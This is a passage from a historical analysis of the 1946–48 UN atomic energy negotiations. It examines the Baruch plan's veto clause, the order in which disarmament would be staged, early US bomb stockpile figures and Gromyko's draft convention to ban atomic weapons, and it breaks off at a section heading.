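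If a small country with no great power behind it seized an atomic plant, no permanent member would have any reason to protect it, and the Security Council could act under the existing rule. If Poland seized one, the Soviet Union could veto sanctions under the existing rule but not under the new one. Even without a veto to stop them, the other members would have to consider whether Soviet troops would defend Poland. Removing the veto therefore made a legal difference for the great powers and their allies, which nobody could punish without risking a general war.

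If American troops had occupied one of the Authority's plants in Tennessee, the Soviet Union would have needed seven votes for sanctions. Judging by the record of 1946 to 1948, it might have found two. A Soviet official who worked through this case would have concluded that the new rule threatened his own country but hardly affected the United States.

### Was the clause worth the trouble?

The example supports Acheson's objection that a serious violation by a great power would lead to war whatever the treaty said, because the last step hardly depends on how the Council voted. The consultants had also expected war to follow a violation. On this view, Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to make a large concession of principle for the sake of a resolution that the United States did not need.

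The best reply is that the resolution would have been useful even if it could not win a war. It would have made an attack on the plant lawful, which matters to governments that take the Charter seriously and to leaders who have to persuade a parliament. It would also have required countries that preferred to stay out of the dispute to join an embargo, and established publicly that the treaty had been broken.

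Redefining armed attack could also have secured the first of these advantages. The embargo is harder to replace because, without a binding decision, some countries would have kept trading.

The third advantage is much smaller than it looks. The treaty would have named the seizure of a plant as a violation, and the Authority would have reported any seizure to everyone. If the Council had then voted nine to one, with the plant's occupier casting the only vote against, other countries could have learned most of what they needed to know from that veto. A binding verdict would have added more in unclear cases, such as the obstruction of an inspector, but those were the cases in which the Soviet Union had most reason to fear an unfair majority.

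The no-veto clause would mainly have provided a compulsory embargo and some legal cover. It is harder to know whether it prevented an agreement. If the Soviet Union would have signed an otherwise identical treaty that kept the veto, Baruch gave up far too much by insisting on the clause. Gromyko's speech of 24 July suggests that it would not have signed, because he rejected the independent Authority as well as the voting rule. In that case, the clause did little to prevent an agreement, but it gave the Soviet Union a respectable ground for refusing.

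### Majority votes "in appropriate cases"

The Soviet Union did change its position on voting in the Authority's daily work. The Commission's first report contained two provisions against the veto. Under the first, a Mexican amendment, the unanimity rule should have "no relation to the work" of the control agency, and no government could use a veto to obstruct control or inspection. The second, on punishment, denied a wilful violator any legal right, "by veto or otherwise", to escape the consequences. The working committee could not agree on either provision and sent both to the full Commission marked as points of difference.

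On 30 December, Gromyko said it was "indisputable" that the organs of control and inspection should work under their own rules, which should provide for majority decisions "in appropriate cases". Kihss reported that during the autumn's Assembly debates Molotov had already endorsed removing the veto from day-to-day operations. Gromyko confirmed this in February, when he told the Security Council that Molotov had made the Soviet attitude clear at the last session of the Assembly.

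He conceded nothing on punishment, and in the same speech of 30 December he asked the Commission to remove the veto clause from the report.

The value of the concession on daily work depended on which cases were "appropriate", a point that needed clarification. The concession would have been significant if a majority of the control body could order an inspection of a factory that the Soviet government wanted to keep closed, but nearly worthless if the majority could decide only such matters as staff rosters and the format of reports.

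Wu, drawing on Bechhoefer, blames Baruch for missing a chance to bargain when the Soviet Union proposed the formula as an amendment in 1947, because he would accept nothing less than his original proposal. But Baruch had resigned in January 1947, before Gromyko put the formula to the Security Council on 14 February and promised written amendments. Warren Austin replied for the United States.

Austin said he was pleased that Gromyko wanted violators punished, and he thought the disagreement had narrowed to a question of law. He said the Soviet Union had to decide whether to accept a control system "within the Charter and outside the scope of enforcement by the Security Council". Austin's position differed from Baruch's because he was asking whether enforcement could bypass the Council, which would have left the veto unchanged. He did not address the sentence about majority votes, and said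 only that the United States might comment further after seeing the Soviet amendments.

The criticism better fits Baruch's conduct six weeks earlier. He was present on 30 December when Gromyko offered the same formula in almost the same words. According to Kihss, Baruch "tersely moved adoption" of the report, and the Commission voted that afternoon. He had spent December pressing for a decision before the membership changed at the end of the year, and stopping to ask what the formula meant would have risked missing that deadline.

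In 1947, other members of the Council pressed Gromyko on the point he had not conceded. According to a record published by the United Nations, one of them cited his statement that violators must not go unpunished and argued that, if everyone agreed on this, punishment could not depend on the will of a single permanent member.

### Refusing "for the wrong reason"

Bechhoefer concluded that Baruch's stand on the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason". The quarrel over the veto was about the great powers' political relations in general. It had little to do with whether an international body should run the dangerous plants or whether inspectors could go where they needed to, the questions that would have decided whether the plan worked. Bechhoefer thought that discussing majority votes "in appropriate cases" would have moved the argument from the veto to the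 control body's powers, a much less sensitive subject. The Soviet Union would then have had to give details or decline to.

This is persuasive as a criticism of American tactics. Many governments and newspaper readers could sympathise with a country that defended the Charter, but fewer with one that refused to let inspectors in. Kihss told his readers on the last day of 1946 that the veto over punishments was "the only major item of divergence". Anyone who believed him would have thought the two sides were close to agreement and that an American demand about voting was holding it up.

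Bechhoefer's phrase is less fair as an account of Soviet motives, because it implies that the veto was a side issue for Moscow. The votes in the Commission and the Council suggest otherwise. The Soviet government expected to lose votes nine to one, so who would judge it mattered as much to it as who would own the plants.

Gromyko's objections went beyond the veto. In July he had attacked the independent Authority. On 30 December he said that the first step should be a decision to prohibit atomic weapons, and that the American plan put this off until the controls were in place. That objection would have remained even if Baruch had withdrawn the punishment clause.

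## When would the United States have given up its bombs?

The United States never named a date. On 14 June 1946 Baruch offered to stop making atomic bombs, dispose of the existing ones and give the Authority full information on how to produce atomic energy, but only once a control system was operating effectively and the treaty had set punishments. No American official ever explained how to tell when these conditions had been met. The Soviet Union would have had to show its uranium deposits to foreign surveyors near the start. Gromyko objected to this order of steps on 30 December.

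### A promise without a test

In Atomic Archive's text of his speech, Baruch stated the condition twice. The second time, he said the control system had to be "adequate" and become "fully effective". A system might count as effective when the inspectors started work, or only after they had searched the whole Soviet Union and found nothing.

The American delegation went a little further in the first of its three explanatory memoranda, proposing that the treaty itself fix when, and on what conditions, states would have to give up atomic weapons. This was a fair answer to fears of an open-ended promise, because the Soviet Union would have seen the timetable before deciding whether to ratify. But the delegation never proposed a timetable, and Wu found that its second memorandum added nothing about what the United States would contribute during the transition.

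Most of the Commission later agreed that states would eliminate their weapons at the stage that would "clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards protected everyone, but this formula did not specify what evidence would be enough. Under the Commission's first report, the Commission would supervise the transition and decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. The United States usually had a majority there, so the Soviet Union could have done everything the treaty required and still lost the vote on whether to move to the next stage. The United States would have had no formal right to delay the last stage, but it could probably have used its majority to do so.

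In July 1946 Truman wrote privately to Baruch that the United States should not "under any circumstances throw away our gun" until it was sure that "the rest of the world can't arm against us". This was a stricter condition than Baruch had announced. If Truman meant his words literally, no control system could have satisfied him, because any large country with uranium and engineers could eventually make bombs. Even if inspectors reported that a country was not making any, they could not show that it was unable to. The consultants' plan promised only about a year's warning.

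He may not have meant them so literally, since he had approved Baruch's terms before the speech of 14 June. In an October speech at Freedom House in New York, Baruch repeated that the United States would destroy its bombs if the world joined in a pact against atomic war. He also asked why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament in the cause of good will".

### Where the stages came from

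By the autumn of 1945, American policy was already to have safeguards in place before sharing atomic secrets. Truman assured Congress in October that international talks would not deal with how to manufacture the bomb. In November he, Attlee and King offered to share information on the practical uses of atomic energy as soon as "effective enforceable safeguards" had been devised. Both statements concerned only information. In March 1946 Acheson's committee extended the principle to plants and bombs, after overcoming the reluctance of its own consultants.

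The consultants had set out to design a control system that would work, and had given little thought to the transition to it. In their first draft, they said only that the transition had to begin with a survey of raw materials, although Conant had told them earlier that the plan would need stages. When the committee read the draft, Conant, Bush and Groves pressed them to say more about the transition.

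Bush argued that the Soviet Union would be the stronger power if control came in a single step and the United States gave up its atomic monopoly. Demobilisation had left the United States relying mainly on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies.

Acheson saw the early stages partly as a test. Once the new organisation had finished one phase and everyone was "playing pool", it would go on to the next. If the first phase revealed bad faith, the process would stop there. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union and thought that any of them, even one unrelated to atomic energy, might wreck the scheme, so he did not want the United States to give up its lead at the outset. He and Conant regarded even the finished system as mainly a warning device, which made it more important to them that the country be well armed before the system was complete.

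Groves wanted the stages in as much detail as possible, to show "where the American people would come out" if someone double-crossed them. Bush also wanted them to be fairly definite, but Wu suggests this was because he thought a clear schedule would convince other countries that the United States really intended to give up its monopoly. It would have been hard to write one schedule that served both purposes, because if it satisfied Groves that the Americans would be ahead at every step, the Soviets would notice that too.

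The consultants had "serious misgivings", according to a history of the American atomic programme that Wu quotes. They had no illusions about the Soviet Union and accepted that the transition had to be orderly. But they thought writing distrust of other countries into the plan was bad tactics, and they feared it would make the plan look like an American product. They preferred to let the stages emerge from the negotiations. They gave in because someone else would have written the section if they had refused, and the committee agreed that they could treat the subject in a "speculative way".

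In their section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants separated the steps that had to follow a set order from those that governments could arrange as they liked. Control of raw materials had to come first, because nothing else would be secure without it. Governments could negotiate the timing of almost everything that gave the United States its lead: its ore, plants, bombs, stocks of fissile material and weapons laboratory. The consultants thought the timing might decide whether other nations accepted the controls but would not affect whether the controls worked.

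On that view, the United States could have offered to give up its bombs earlier without damaging the control system, but its position would have been weaker if the scheme collapsed halfway. The consultants assured American readers that the plan avoided this risk, because the existing plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition. If the plan broke down, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published this in March, so Soviet officials could read it nearly three months before Baruch spoke.

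In the covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946), Bush, Conant, Groves and McCloy told Byrnes that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it made the proposal or when the Authority began work. It would have to stop "at some stage", and the government would choose the moment in the light of the world situation and under its constitutional processes. They added that they were recommending neither an early halt nor a late one. In June, Baruch tied the halt to a working control system, which ruled out an early one.

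### What each side would have handed over

No government ever agreed to a full schedule. The table below reconstructs one from Baruch's conditions, the consultants' section on the transition, and Acheson's letter, which gives the order in which information and plants would pass to the Authority. The consultants expected every member to share what it knew about a field once the Authority took that field over, so the obligations in the third column would have applied to the United States too. The last column is a judgement about who would have been worse off than before if the process had stopped at that point.

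| Stage | What Washington hands over | What Moscow reveals or gives up | Who is exposed if the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks before a treaty | Scientific information that delegates need in order to judge the plan | Nothing | The United States, slightly |
| Treaty in force and Authority set up | Most of its remaining scientific knowledge, but not industrial know-how or the design of the bomb | A binding promise to admit the Authority's staff | The United States, somewhat more |
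| Raw materials | What it knows about finding and processing ore; control of its own ore | The location and size of its uranium and thorium deposits; its mines; access for surveyors | The Soviet Union, heavily: it has opened its territory while the United States still has its bombs and plants |
| Production of fissile material | Industrial know-how; the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the plutonium plants at Hanford | Any reactors or separation plants of its own | Both: the United States no longer controls its plants, and the Soviet Union has given up its own while American bombs may remain |
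| Explosives | Its bombs, its stocks of fissile material, the Los Alamos laboratory and the design of the bomb | Any weapons research of its own | The United States, which has lost its monopoly, although large plants still stand on its soil |

The American concessions in the first two rows were real. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the talks might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build atomic weapons in five years. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years after the letter. If the scheme had collapsed after the United States released the information, the Soviet Union would have kept whatever it had learned.

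The raw-materials stage would have hurt the Soviet Union more. Surveyors looking for uranium would have had to travel widely and would have seen much else along the way. If the scheme then failed, the United States would have known where the Soviet mines were and would still have been the only country with atomic bombs to use against them. A country that controls its own ore can also build bombs in secret, so handing control to the Authority would have begun to close off the Soviet programme while the American one continued. The consultants suggested that the treaty might at first limit the Authority's freedom to change how ore was shared among countries. That would have slowed the damage to a Soviet bomb programme, but it would not have kept the deposits secret.

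The American order still had much in its favor. By the end, the United States would have given up more than anyone else, because it had bombs and the Soviet Union did not. The consultants wrote that the plan, in full operation, would remove nearly everything that gave the United States its advantage. Giving up the bombs first would also have required the United States to trust a control system that did not yet exist, while Soviet armies were in the middle of Europe. But the American order required Moscow to make its concessions before it could find out whether the Americans would complete the last stage and give up their bombs.

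### Bombs built and tested during the talks

The United States kept making bombs throughout the negotiations. Its official count is in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) recounts that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released the early figures in 1993, although the department noted that those up to 1948 were already no longer secret. NRDC, an American environmental group, gives higher totals in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*.

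| Year | Bombs built | Stockpile (Department of Energy) | Stockpile (NRDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 | 235 |

On either count the arsenal was tiny in 1946 and grew quickly from 1948. The Air Force could have dropped fewer bombs at short notice than even these small numbers suggest. According to Wellerstein's *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)* (2012), the United States had no assembled weapons through 1947, although it had fissile material and other parts. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes Groves's struggle in 1946 to keep the production system going, and the fear that technical trouble would close at least part of Hanford. Truman did not learn the true state of the stockpile until 1947, and someone who was present remembered that he "looked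 grim and gray". When he wrote to Baruch about "our gun" the summer before, he did not know how small the stockpile was.

This weakens Bush's argument somewhat. He wanted to keep the bomb because it made up for the missing soldiers, and a handful of unassembled bombs could not have done that well. But the plants were probably worth more to the United States than the stockpile. It had the only working ones, and in a long war it could have made more bombs while the Soviet Union had none.

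The tests at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, were much more visible. The Navy assembled a fleet of target ships there, and the United States exploded one bomb on 1 July 1946 and another on 25 July. The first test came seventeen days after Baruch offered to give up the bomb, and the second came the day after Gromyko rejected the American memorandum on the veto. Between the two tests, Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote to Truman that he was troubled by a growing feeling among Americans that the only way to head off another war was to arm "to the teeth" (History Matters, 1946). *Announced United States Nuclear Tests* lists no tests in 1947 and three in 1948.

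The Bikini tests did not break any promise, because Baruch had never offered to stop testing during the talks. The Department of Energy's *International Control* points out that the Soviet Union also continued its crash programme to build a bomb during the debate. But the Soviet programme was secret, while newspapers reported the American tests.

Some Americans saw the problem. On 4 October 1946 Richard Tolman, a physicist who was Baruch's scientific adviser, sent Hancock a classified memorandum on whether the United States should stop making bombs immediately. The argument for stopping was that it is hard to persuade another government to accept restrictions while enlarging one's own arsenal. Tolman, whom Wellerstein describes as conservative and usually in agreement with Groves, was sceptical of the idea. He expected the Soviet Union to say that production was continuing in secret, or that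 the United States already had a large stock. He also warned that stopping with great publicity and later starting again would have a serious effect on international relations.

Tolman was right that an unverified halt would have proved little. He thought Soviet suspicion might at least help to show why inspection was necessary. The consultants had already suggested a way to address that suspicion. Their list of possible early tasks for the Authority included a system for recording what went on in American production plants, as well as in the raw-materials field. With such a system, the Authority could have told other governments whether the plants were still making fissile material. The United States built only four bombs in 1947, so it would have forgone few weapons by halting that year. The loss of secrecy would have been more serious, because a careful count would have shown how small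 the stockpile was.

### Why "destruction" and "disposal" meant different things

The Commission also argued over what should happen to the bombs once the United States gave them up. Its first report used the term "disposal", meaning that technicians would take the bombs apart and the nuclear fuel inside would go to peaceful uses. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment that called for the "destruction" of finished and unfinished weapons but did not mention the fuel.

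The difference mattered because the fuel is the hard part to make. A bomb consists of a core of uranium-235 or plutonium inside a mechanism that sets off the chain reaction. The mechanism is mostly metalwork, electrical parts and ordinary explosives, and a country that has already built one can build another fairly quickly. To replace the core, it needs the output of plants like Oak Ridge or Hanford. A government that destroyed its bomb mechanisms but kept the cores could rebuild its weapons long before a country without fissile material could make its first.

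If Wellerstein is right that the United States had no assembled weapons in 1947, a treaty banning only complete bombs would have required it to destroy nothing. It could have signed, kept its parts and cores in separate buildings, and remained the only country able to fight an atomic war.

During the debate, the American representative said that the real issue was who would control the fuel from dismantled weapons. The Soviet representative agreed that nobody should destroy the fuel, because that would waste a valuable material. But he insisted that the Commission could not discuss control separately from the destruction of the weapons. The members tried to write a resolution but could not agree even on a definition of "destruction".

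The Americans had the stronger argument on the technical question, and their answer should have appealed to Moscow, since the fuel was American at the time. But it revived the dispute over sequencing. Someone has to take custody of the fuel when a bomb is dismantled, and under the majority plan that would have been the Authority. Until the Authority existed and worked, the fuel would have stayed with the United States. Proper disposal therefore had to wait for control, an argument the Soviet Union had heard before. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the Soviet proposal as a reversal of the American order. The proposal's three-month deadline for destroying weapons would have expired long before any international body was ready to receive the cores.

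### How much trust did each order require?

A small calculation can show why stages appealed to Acheson but did not reassure Moscow. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any 1946 document.

Suppose a state gains 10 if an agreement succeeds and gets nothing if it stays out. If it gives up its weapons in one large step and the other side cheats, it loses 40. Let *p* be its confidence that the other side is honest. Joining is worthwhile on average only if 10*p* is greater than 40(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 80 per cent.

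Suppose instead that the process begins with a small step, which always exposes a cheat, and that the state loses 10 if the other side cheats. The state then joins if 10*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), so it needs to be more than 50 per cent confident of the other side's good faith. A government that was 60 per cent confident would reject the single large step but accept the stages. Acheson reasoned in much this way when he said that the process would stop if the first phase revealed bad faith.

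But a government that plans to cheat has little reason to do so early, because breaking the agreement at the first step gains it almost nothing and puts everyone on guard. A patient cheat would let in the surveyors, answer their questions, and wait until the other side had given up its bombs. If every cheat is patient, the loss is 40 again and the state again needs more than 80 per cent confidence, so the stages have not helped.

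If half the possible cheats are patient and half are not, the average loss to a cheat is 25, and the state needs to be just over 71 per cent confident before it starts. A clean first stage raises the state's confidence, because the impatient cheats would have revealed themselves. But a state that began 60 per cent confident would then be only 75 per cent confident, which is still too low for the last step, where it stands to lose 40.

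The American plan partly addressed this problem, because control of raw materials would have tested a government's good faith and also made it harder for that government to build bombs later, even if it had long planned to. If the early controls cut the loss from a late betrayal from 40 to 20, the state would need to be about 67 per cent confident instead of 80. Stages work best when each one removes some of a cheat's options, but this also means that a country that gives up its options first loses more.

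The Soviet Union, by contrast, faced its largest risks first. Suppose that opening its territory and handing over its ore would have left it 40 worse off if the United States then kept its bombs. It would have needed to be more than 80 per cent confident of American good faith at the beginning, when it had seen almost no evidence of it. The United States could start at a little over 50 per cent and watch how the Soviet Union behaved before risking anything large. The calculation also assumes that a state which stays out gets nothing, whereas the Soviet Union could expect to have its own bomb in a few years.

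From the Soviet point of view, the United States might have been the one to cooperate patiently and then cheat. It could have handed over its scientific papers and attended every meeting in good faith, giving up little, and then declined to dispose of its bombs. It could have done so without breaking the treaty, by arguing that the controls were not yet fully effective. The Soviet government could therefore have learned very little from American cooperation in the early stages about whether the United States would carry out the only stage that would end its monopoly.

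Truman and Baruch may not have intended to behave that way, but the Soviet Union had no means of checking, and the lack of a date made its suspicion harder to answer. A timetable would have helped, because everyone would have seen a refusal to disarm after a fixed day. It would have helped more if the Americans had made an early concession, such as a halt to production that the Authority could verify at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Bush would still have worried about the Soviet armies, and he could have replied that a small stockpile would balance them even less well once it stopped growing.

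Both sides could also have made their concessions at the same time. The Soviet Union moved towards this in 1948, when it offered to bring the ban and the controls into force simultaneously. By the end of that year, the American stockpile had grown from 13 bombs to 50.

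## What did Gromyko propose instead?

On 19 June 1946, Gromyko proposed to the Commission a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and make every country destroy its stocks within three months. A committee would work on methods of control. Under this plan, the United States would have given up its bombs first, with only the Soviet government's word that it was not building any.

### The draft convention, article by article

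Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, set out the ban in eight articles. The UN printed them on 24 June as document AEC/7, which is three pages long. Article 1 holds the ban itself. Each country would promise:

- not to use atomic weapons in any circumstances;
- to prohibit making and storing them;
- to destroy its stocks of finished and unfinished atomic weapons within three months.

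The ban on use had no exceptions, so it would have prohibited even the atomic retaliation that Admiral Leahy wanted to allow. A country that had kept the treaty would have had no bombs to retaliate with anyway.

The draft does not define "unfinished." The word would have covered bombs kept in parts, as the American ones seem to have been, and presumably a plutonium core shaped for a bomb, but it might not have covered plutonium stored in a vault at Hanford. The draft also does not mention plants or fissile material, so the United States could have gone on producing plutonium, and the Soviet Union could have started, without either breaking the treaty.

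In the published text, the three months run from the day the convention takes effect. The Australian delegation to the United Nations, in a cable home that evening, counted them from signature, which could have been much earlier.

Article 2 makes any violation a grave international crime against humanity. Article 3 gives each country six months to pass laws that punish violators severely. That deadline falls three months after the one for destroying the bombs. Such laws could deal with a smuggler or a disloyal engineer, but they could do little to stop a government that had decided to build a bomb, because it would not prosecute the people it had hired to do so.

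Under Articles 4 and 5, the convention would last indefinitely and be open to any country, whether or not it was a UN member. No article deals with withdrawal.

Under Article 6, the convention would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members of the Council, had ratified it. The United States could therefore have stopped it by declining to ratify, just as the Soviet Union could have stopped Baruch's plan. Once the convention was in force, Article 7 would have bound every state in the world. This is a strange clause for a Soviet draft, because treaties normally bind only the states that accept them and Gromyko spent much of that summer defending national sovereignty.

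### The two committees

According to the New Zealand newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, Gromyko told the Commission that the secret of producing atomic energy could not stay with one country or group of countries for ever. Many countries would eventually have it, he said, so governments should organise the exchange of information properly.

Gromyko's companion paper, *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), called for two committees, each with a representative from every country on the Commission.

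One committee would consider how to exchange scientific information. The Australian cable shows that Gromyko interpreted this broadly, to include technological processes, methods of industrial production, and the forms, sources and locations of raw materials. Acheson's committee had meant to withhold industrial know-how until the Authority took over the plants, but Gromyko put it on the agenda at once. The item on raw materials, however, would also have raised the question of where the Soviet Union's own uranium was.

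The other committee would look for ways to prevent the harmful use of atomic energy. It would prepare agreements like the draft convention and study how to police production, organise control and devise sanctions.

Gromyko was willing to discuss control. He offered a finished treaty text that set a deadline for destroying weapons, but he left every means of checking compliance for a committee to discuss.

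### What the draft left out

The convention provided for no inspectors, so nobody would have counted the American bombs before the three months began or watched technicians destroy them. No country would have had to report its uranium or reactors, and no one would have had the right to search for a hidden plant.

Gromyko's proposed convention also contained no promise that a control agreement would follow. According to the Department of Energy's history, he wanted governments to consider measures for "the strict observance of the terms and obligations" only after the convention was in force. The ban had no expiry date and would have applied even if the committee on control never produced a result.

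According to *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper account of the debate, the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens pointed out in July that the Soviet plan had no system of inspection or sanctions to accompany the ban unless the Security Council approved one. He thought that was a remote possibility.

### Gromyko's defence

Gromyko answered his critics in closed committee meetings on 26 and 31 July. He called his proposal practical and said that other countries' plans looked radical but could not get the world to its goal.

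His best argument on 26 July was based on the General Assembly's instruction to the Commission to make sure that atomic energy would not be used for mass destruction. If every country agreed with that aim, he asked, why should any of them be stockpiling atomic weapons? The question was awkward for the United States, which had exploded a bomb at Bikini the day before. But his reading of the mandate was incomplete, because the Assembly had asked for safeguards to protect complying countries as well as for the elimination of the weapons.

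He also argued that countries could conclude a convention against the atomic bomb because they had already concluded conventions against weapons such as poison gas. Van Kleffens replied with a list of prohibitions that had failed, including those on poisoning wells, small explosive projectiles and dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body. Thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, yet all the major powers had continued their research and held large stocks before and during the war.

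The gas example was more complicated than either man acknowledged. The protocol banned using gas but not stockpiling it, and the European powers did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War. That seems to favour Gromyko, but each side knew the other had gas, and fear of retaliation probably did at least as much as the treaty to prevent its use. Gromyko's draft would have removed the threat of atomic retaliation, because countries that obeyed it would have had no atomic weapons left. The history of gas gives more support to Leahy's idea of a ban backed by retaliation.

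When the American, Dutch and other delegates asked how to make the ban effective, Gromyko said the Commission might have to work out some of the details, according to *Russian Plan for Control Convention*.

On 31 July Gromyko said the United States greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, the Ashburton Guardian reported. He said that no inspection could guarantee peace and that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations. He added that the UN itself could survive only if countries strictly observed their treaties.

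Gromyko was right that inspection could not guarantee anything, and some Americans agreed. The consultants behind the Acheson-Lilienthal report had rejected a system that relied mainly on inspectors. In August, Groves told Baruch's delegation that it would not be hard to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside one of the larger American factories. The State Department published the record as *Notes of a Meeting* (1946).

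But if a plant was easy to hide from inspectors, it would have been even easier to hide without them. The consultants' solution was international ownership of the plants, which Gromyko also rejected. That left cooperation as his only safeguard, and governments wanted a treaty because they could not count on each other to cooperate.

Gromyko also complained that no country had the right to tell the others to accept its plan or have no convention at all. This was a fair description of the American position. At the August meeting Hancock explained that he had avoided the word "compromise" when he answered the charge. He did not want to fall into "Gromyko's trap", but he also did not want to imply that the Americans would give way on their basic principles, which he said they had no intention of doing.

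Alexandre Parodi, the French delegate, said the Commission had worked fast and found only obstacles. He suggested that it ask its scientific and technical committee whether effective control was possible. Gromyko said nobody questioned the need for some kind of control, and the committee adopted Parodi's suggestion.

### "Thoroughly disingenuous"

Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote the harshest American assessment of the draft a week after Gromyko presented it. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous". He thought it tended to win the Soviet Union moral leadership on atomic energy and to obscure the basic issue of inspection. Four days earlier, he had reported that the Soviet press had printed most of Gromyko's speech but had not yet described Baruch's proposal.

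Smith doubted that a logical refutation would be enough. He suggested that the United States offer to discuss the control of all weapons, provided the talks led to unhampered international inspection of military establishments and factories. He would welcome Soviet acceptance, but thought a refusal would also be useful because it would show everyone what Moscow's proposals were worth. He said Washington should make the offer only if it was sincere.

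Officials in Washington were not persuaded. Llewellyn Thompson, who ran the State Department's Eastern European division, agreed that inspection was the basic issue but warned that bringing in every other weapon might obscure it further. The department's Office of Special Political Affairs disagreed with Smith on nearly everything. According to Doyle, it thought the Soviet Union had not seized moral leadership and that inspection was probably not yet the basic issue. It also pointed out that the United States might not want unhampered inspection of its own bases and factories.

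Smith offered no evidence of what Soviet leaders intended, and the text of the draft supports him only in part. The Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb when it proposed a ban that nobody could check, which does look disingenuous. But it was the weaker country and only its rival had the weapon, so it had an obvious interest in getting rid of the weapon and could have wanted the ban sincerely.

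The American delegation was milder in public. Newspapers reported in July that it saw no difference of principle between the two proposals and thought that outlawing atomic weapons might well be the first thing the Commission agreed on. But it objected to a separate treaty that contained only the ban. Baruch argued that simple renunciation had failed before, and van Kleffens made the same point with his list.

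In private, the Americans found biological weapons, which were also within the Commission's mandate, a harder problem. Hancock said in August that nobody knew an effective way to control them, so the United States could propose only "a mere convention", which might "play into the hands of Gromyko". The delegation's military advisers urged it to leave non-atomic weapons for later. In 1972 governments signed a convention against biological weapons that did not provide for inspection, and the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret programme in breach of it.

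### The bargain after three months

If the Soviet draft had taken effect on 1 January 1947, the United States would have had until the end of March to destroy its bombs, which numbered nine by the official count. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, but it would have given up the right to build one. That would have been a real concession if it meant to keep its word, because it was working hard to build a bomb.

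The United States would have kept its plants, its experts and perhaps much of its fissile material, so its physical losses would have been modest. If it had caught the Soviet Union cheating a year later, it could have quickly resumed making bombs.

Neither government could have checked on the other. Soviet officials would not have seen the nine bombs destroyed, and they could not have known that there were only nine. American officials would have known even less about laboratories in the Soviet Union. An American who tried to hide a few cores would at least have risked exposure by scientists, reporters or members of Congress. That protection was imperfect, since the government had hidden the wartime project from the public and most of Congress for years, but the Soviet Union had nothing comparable.

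After three months, if both countries had complied, the United States would have had no bombs and no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was making any, and the Soviet Union would have stopped its weapons work without knowing whether the Americans had kept some bombs. Each would have had a reason to hedge. The consultants had warned in March that even under a system with inspectors, one country's suspicion of another would be a strong incentive to begin secret work.

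### The case for banning first

Unlike the American plan, Gromyko's draft set a date for the end of the American monopoly. At the August meeting, Groves estimated that the American plan's stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped. Admiral Turner said the United States had made "no definite commitment" to destroy its bombs and worried that the public believed otherwise. General Kenney wanted to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. A Soviet official would therefore have been right to think it unsettled whether the Americans would ever finish the last stage.

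With the bombs gone, the two governments could have negotiated controls without one threatening the other. The Soviet Union would have had less reason to rush its own programme and less to fear from surveyors finding its mines and factories.

A ban would also have changed how the world saw a secret bomb programme. Without one, the Soviet Union broke no atomic agreement by building a bomb and testing it in August 1949. The United States detected that test from outside Soviet territory, and under Gromyko's proposed convention the test would have been an international crime. Evidence from a defector or an intercepted shipment would also have mattered more, because it would have shown a broken promise.

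Some military arguments also favored a ban. Gordon, one of Baruch's advisers, noted in August that any warning of an attack would be very short if bombs remained in the world. If governments destroyed them all and made possession illegal, other countries would have considerably longer to react.

At the same meeting, however, General Lemnitzer said he thought a country would be more tempted to acquire and use bombs if no international body held any. Ten bombs are worth much more when nobody else has one. Gordon's longer warning would have helped only if someone noticed the violation, and the first sign of it might be a test, when the violator would already have the weapon.

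A shared norm would also have constrained the United States more than the Soviet Union. Hancock worried that pressure would grow in the United States against using the bomb and continuing to make it, and Groves wanted to head this off privately. A solemn ban would have strengthened that pressure, which an American government would have found hard to resist. Soviet citizens could not put similar pressure on Stalin.

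The strongest objection to Gromyko's draft is that it would have ended the American monopoly within three months, as the Soviet Union wanted, but left the inspections inside the Soviet Union that the United States wanted to later negotiations. Moscow would then have had little reason to agree to inspectors, and the United States, bound by a treaty of unlimited duration, would have had little left to offer.

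That objection is mainly that nothing linked the ban to the controls. Gromyko could have let observers count and destroy the bombs, or provided for the ban to lapse if no control convention was in force within a year or two. Giving up nine bombs would have been acceptable in return for a binding promise of inspection, but the draft contained no such promise.

By December, most of the Commission had accepted part of Gromyko's case for a ban. According to its draft conclusions, which Gromyko relayed in a telegram of 19 December (Wilson Center, 1946), an agreement outlawing atomic weapons was an essential part of any control system, but could not on its own keep atomic energy peaceful or protect the countries that obeyed it.

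## How did the talks stay deadlocked from late 1946 to 1948?

The two sides could not agree on who would run the dangerous plants or when control would begin. The United States and most of the Commission wanted an international Authority to own the plants, while the Soviet Union would accept only visiting inspectors. The Soviet Union also insisted that a ban on atomic weapons take effect before any inspector started work. It dropped that condition in the autumn of 1948, but it never accepted international ownership, which remained in every plan the majority offered.

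### The scientists' answer

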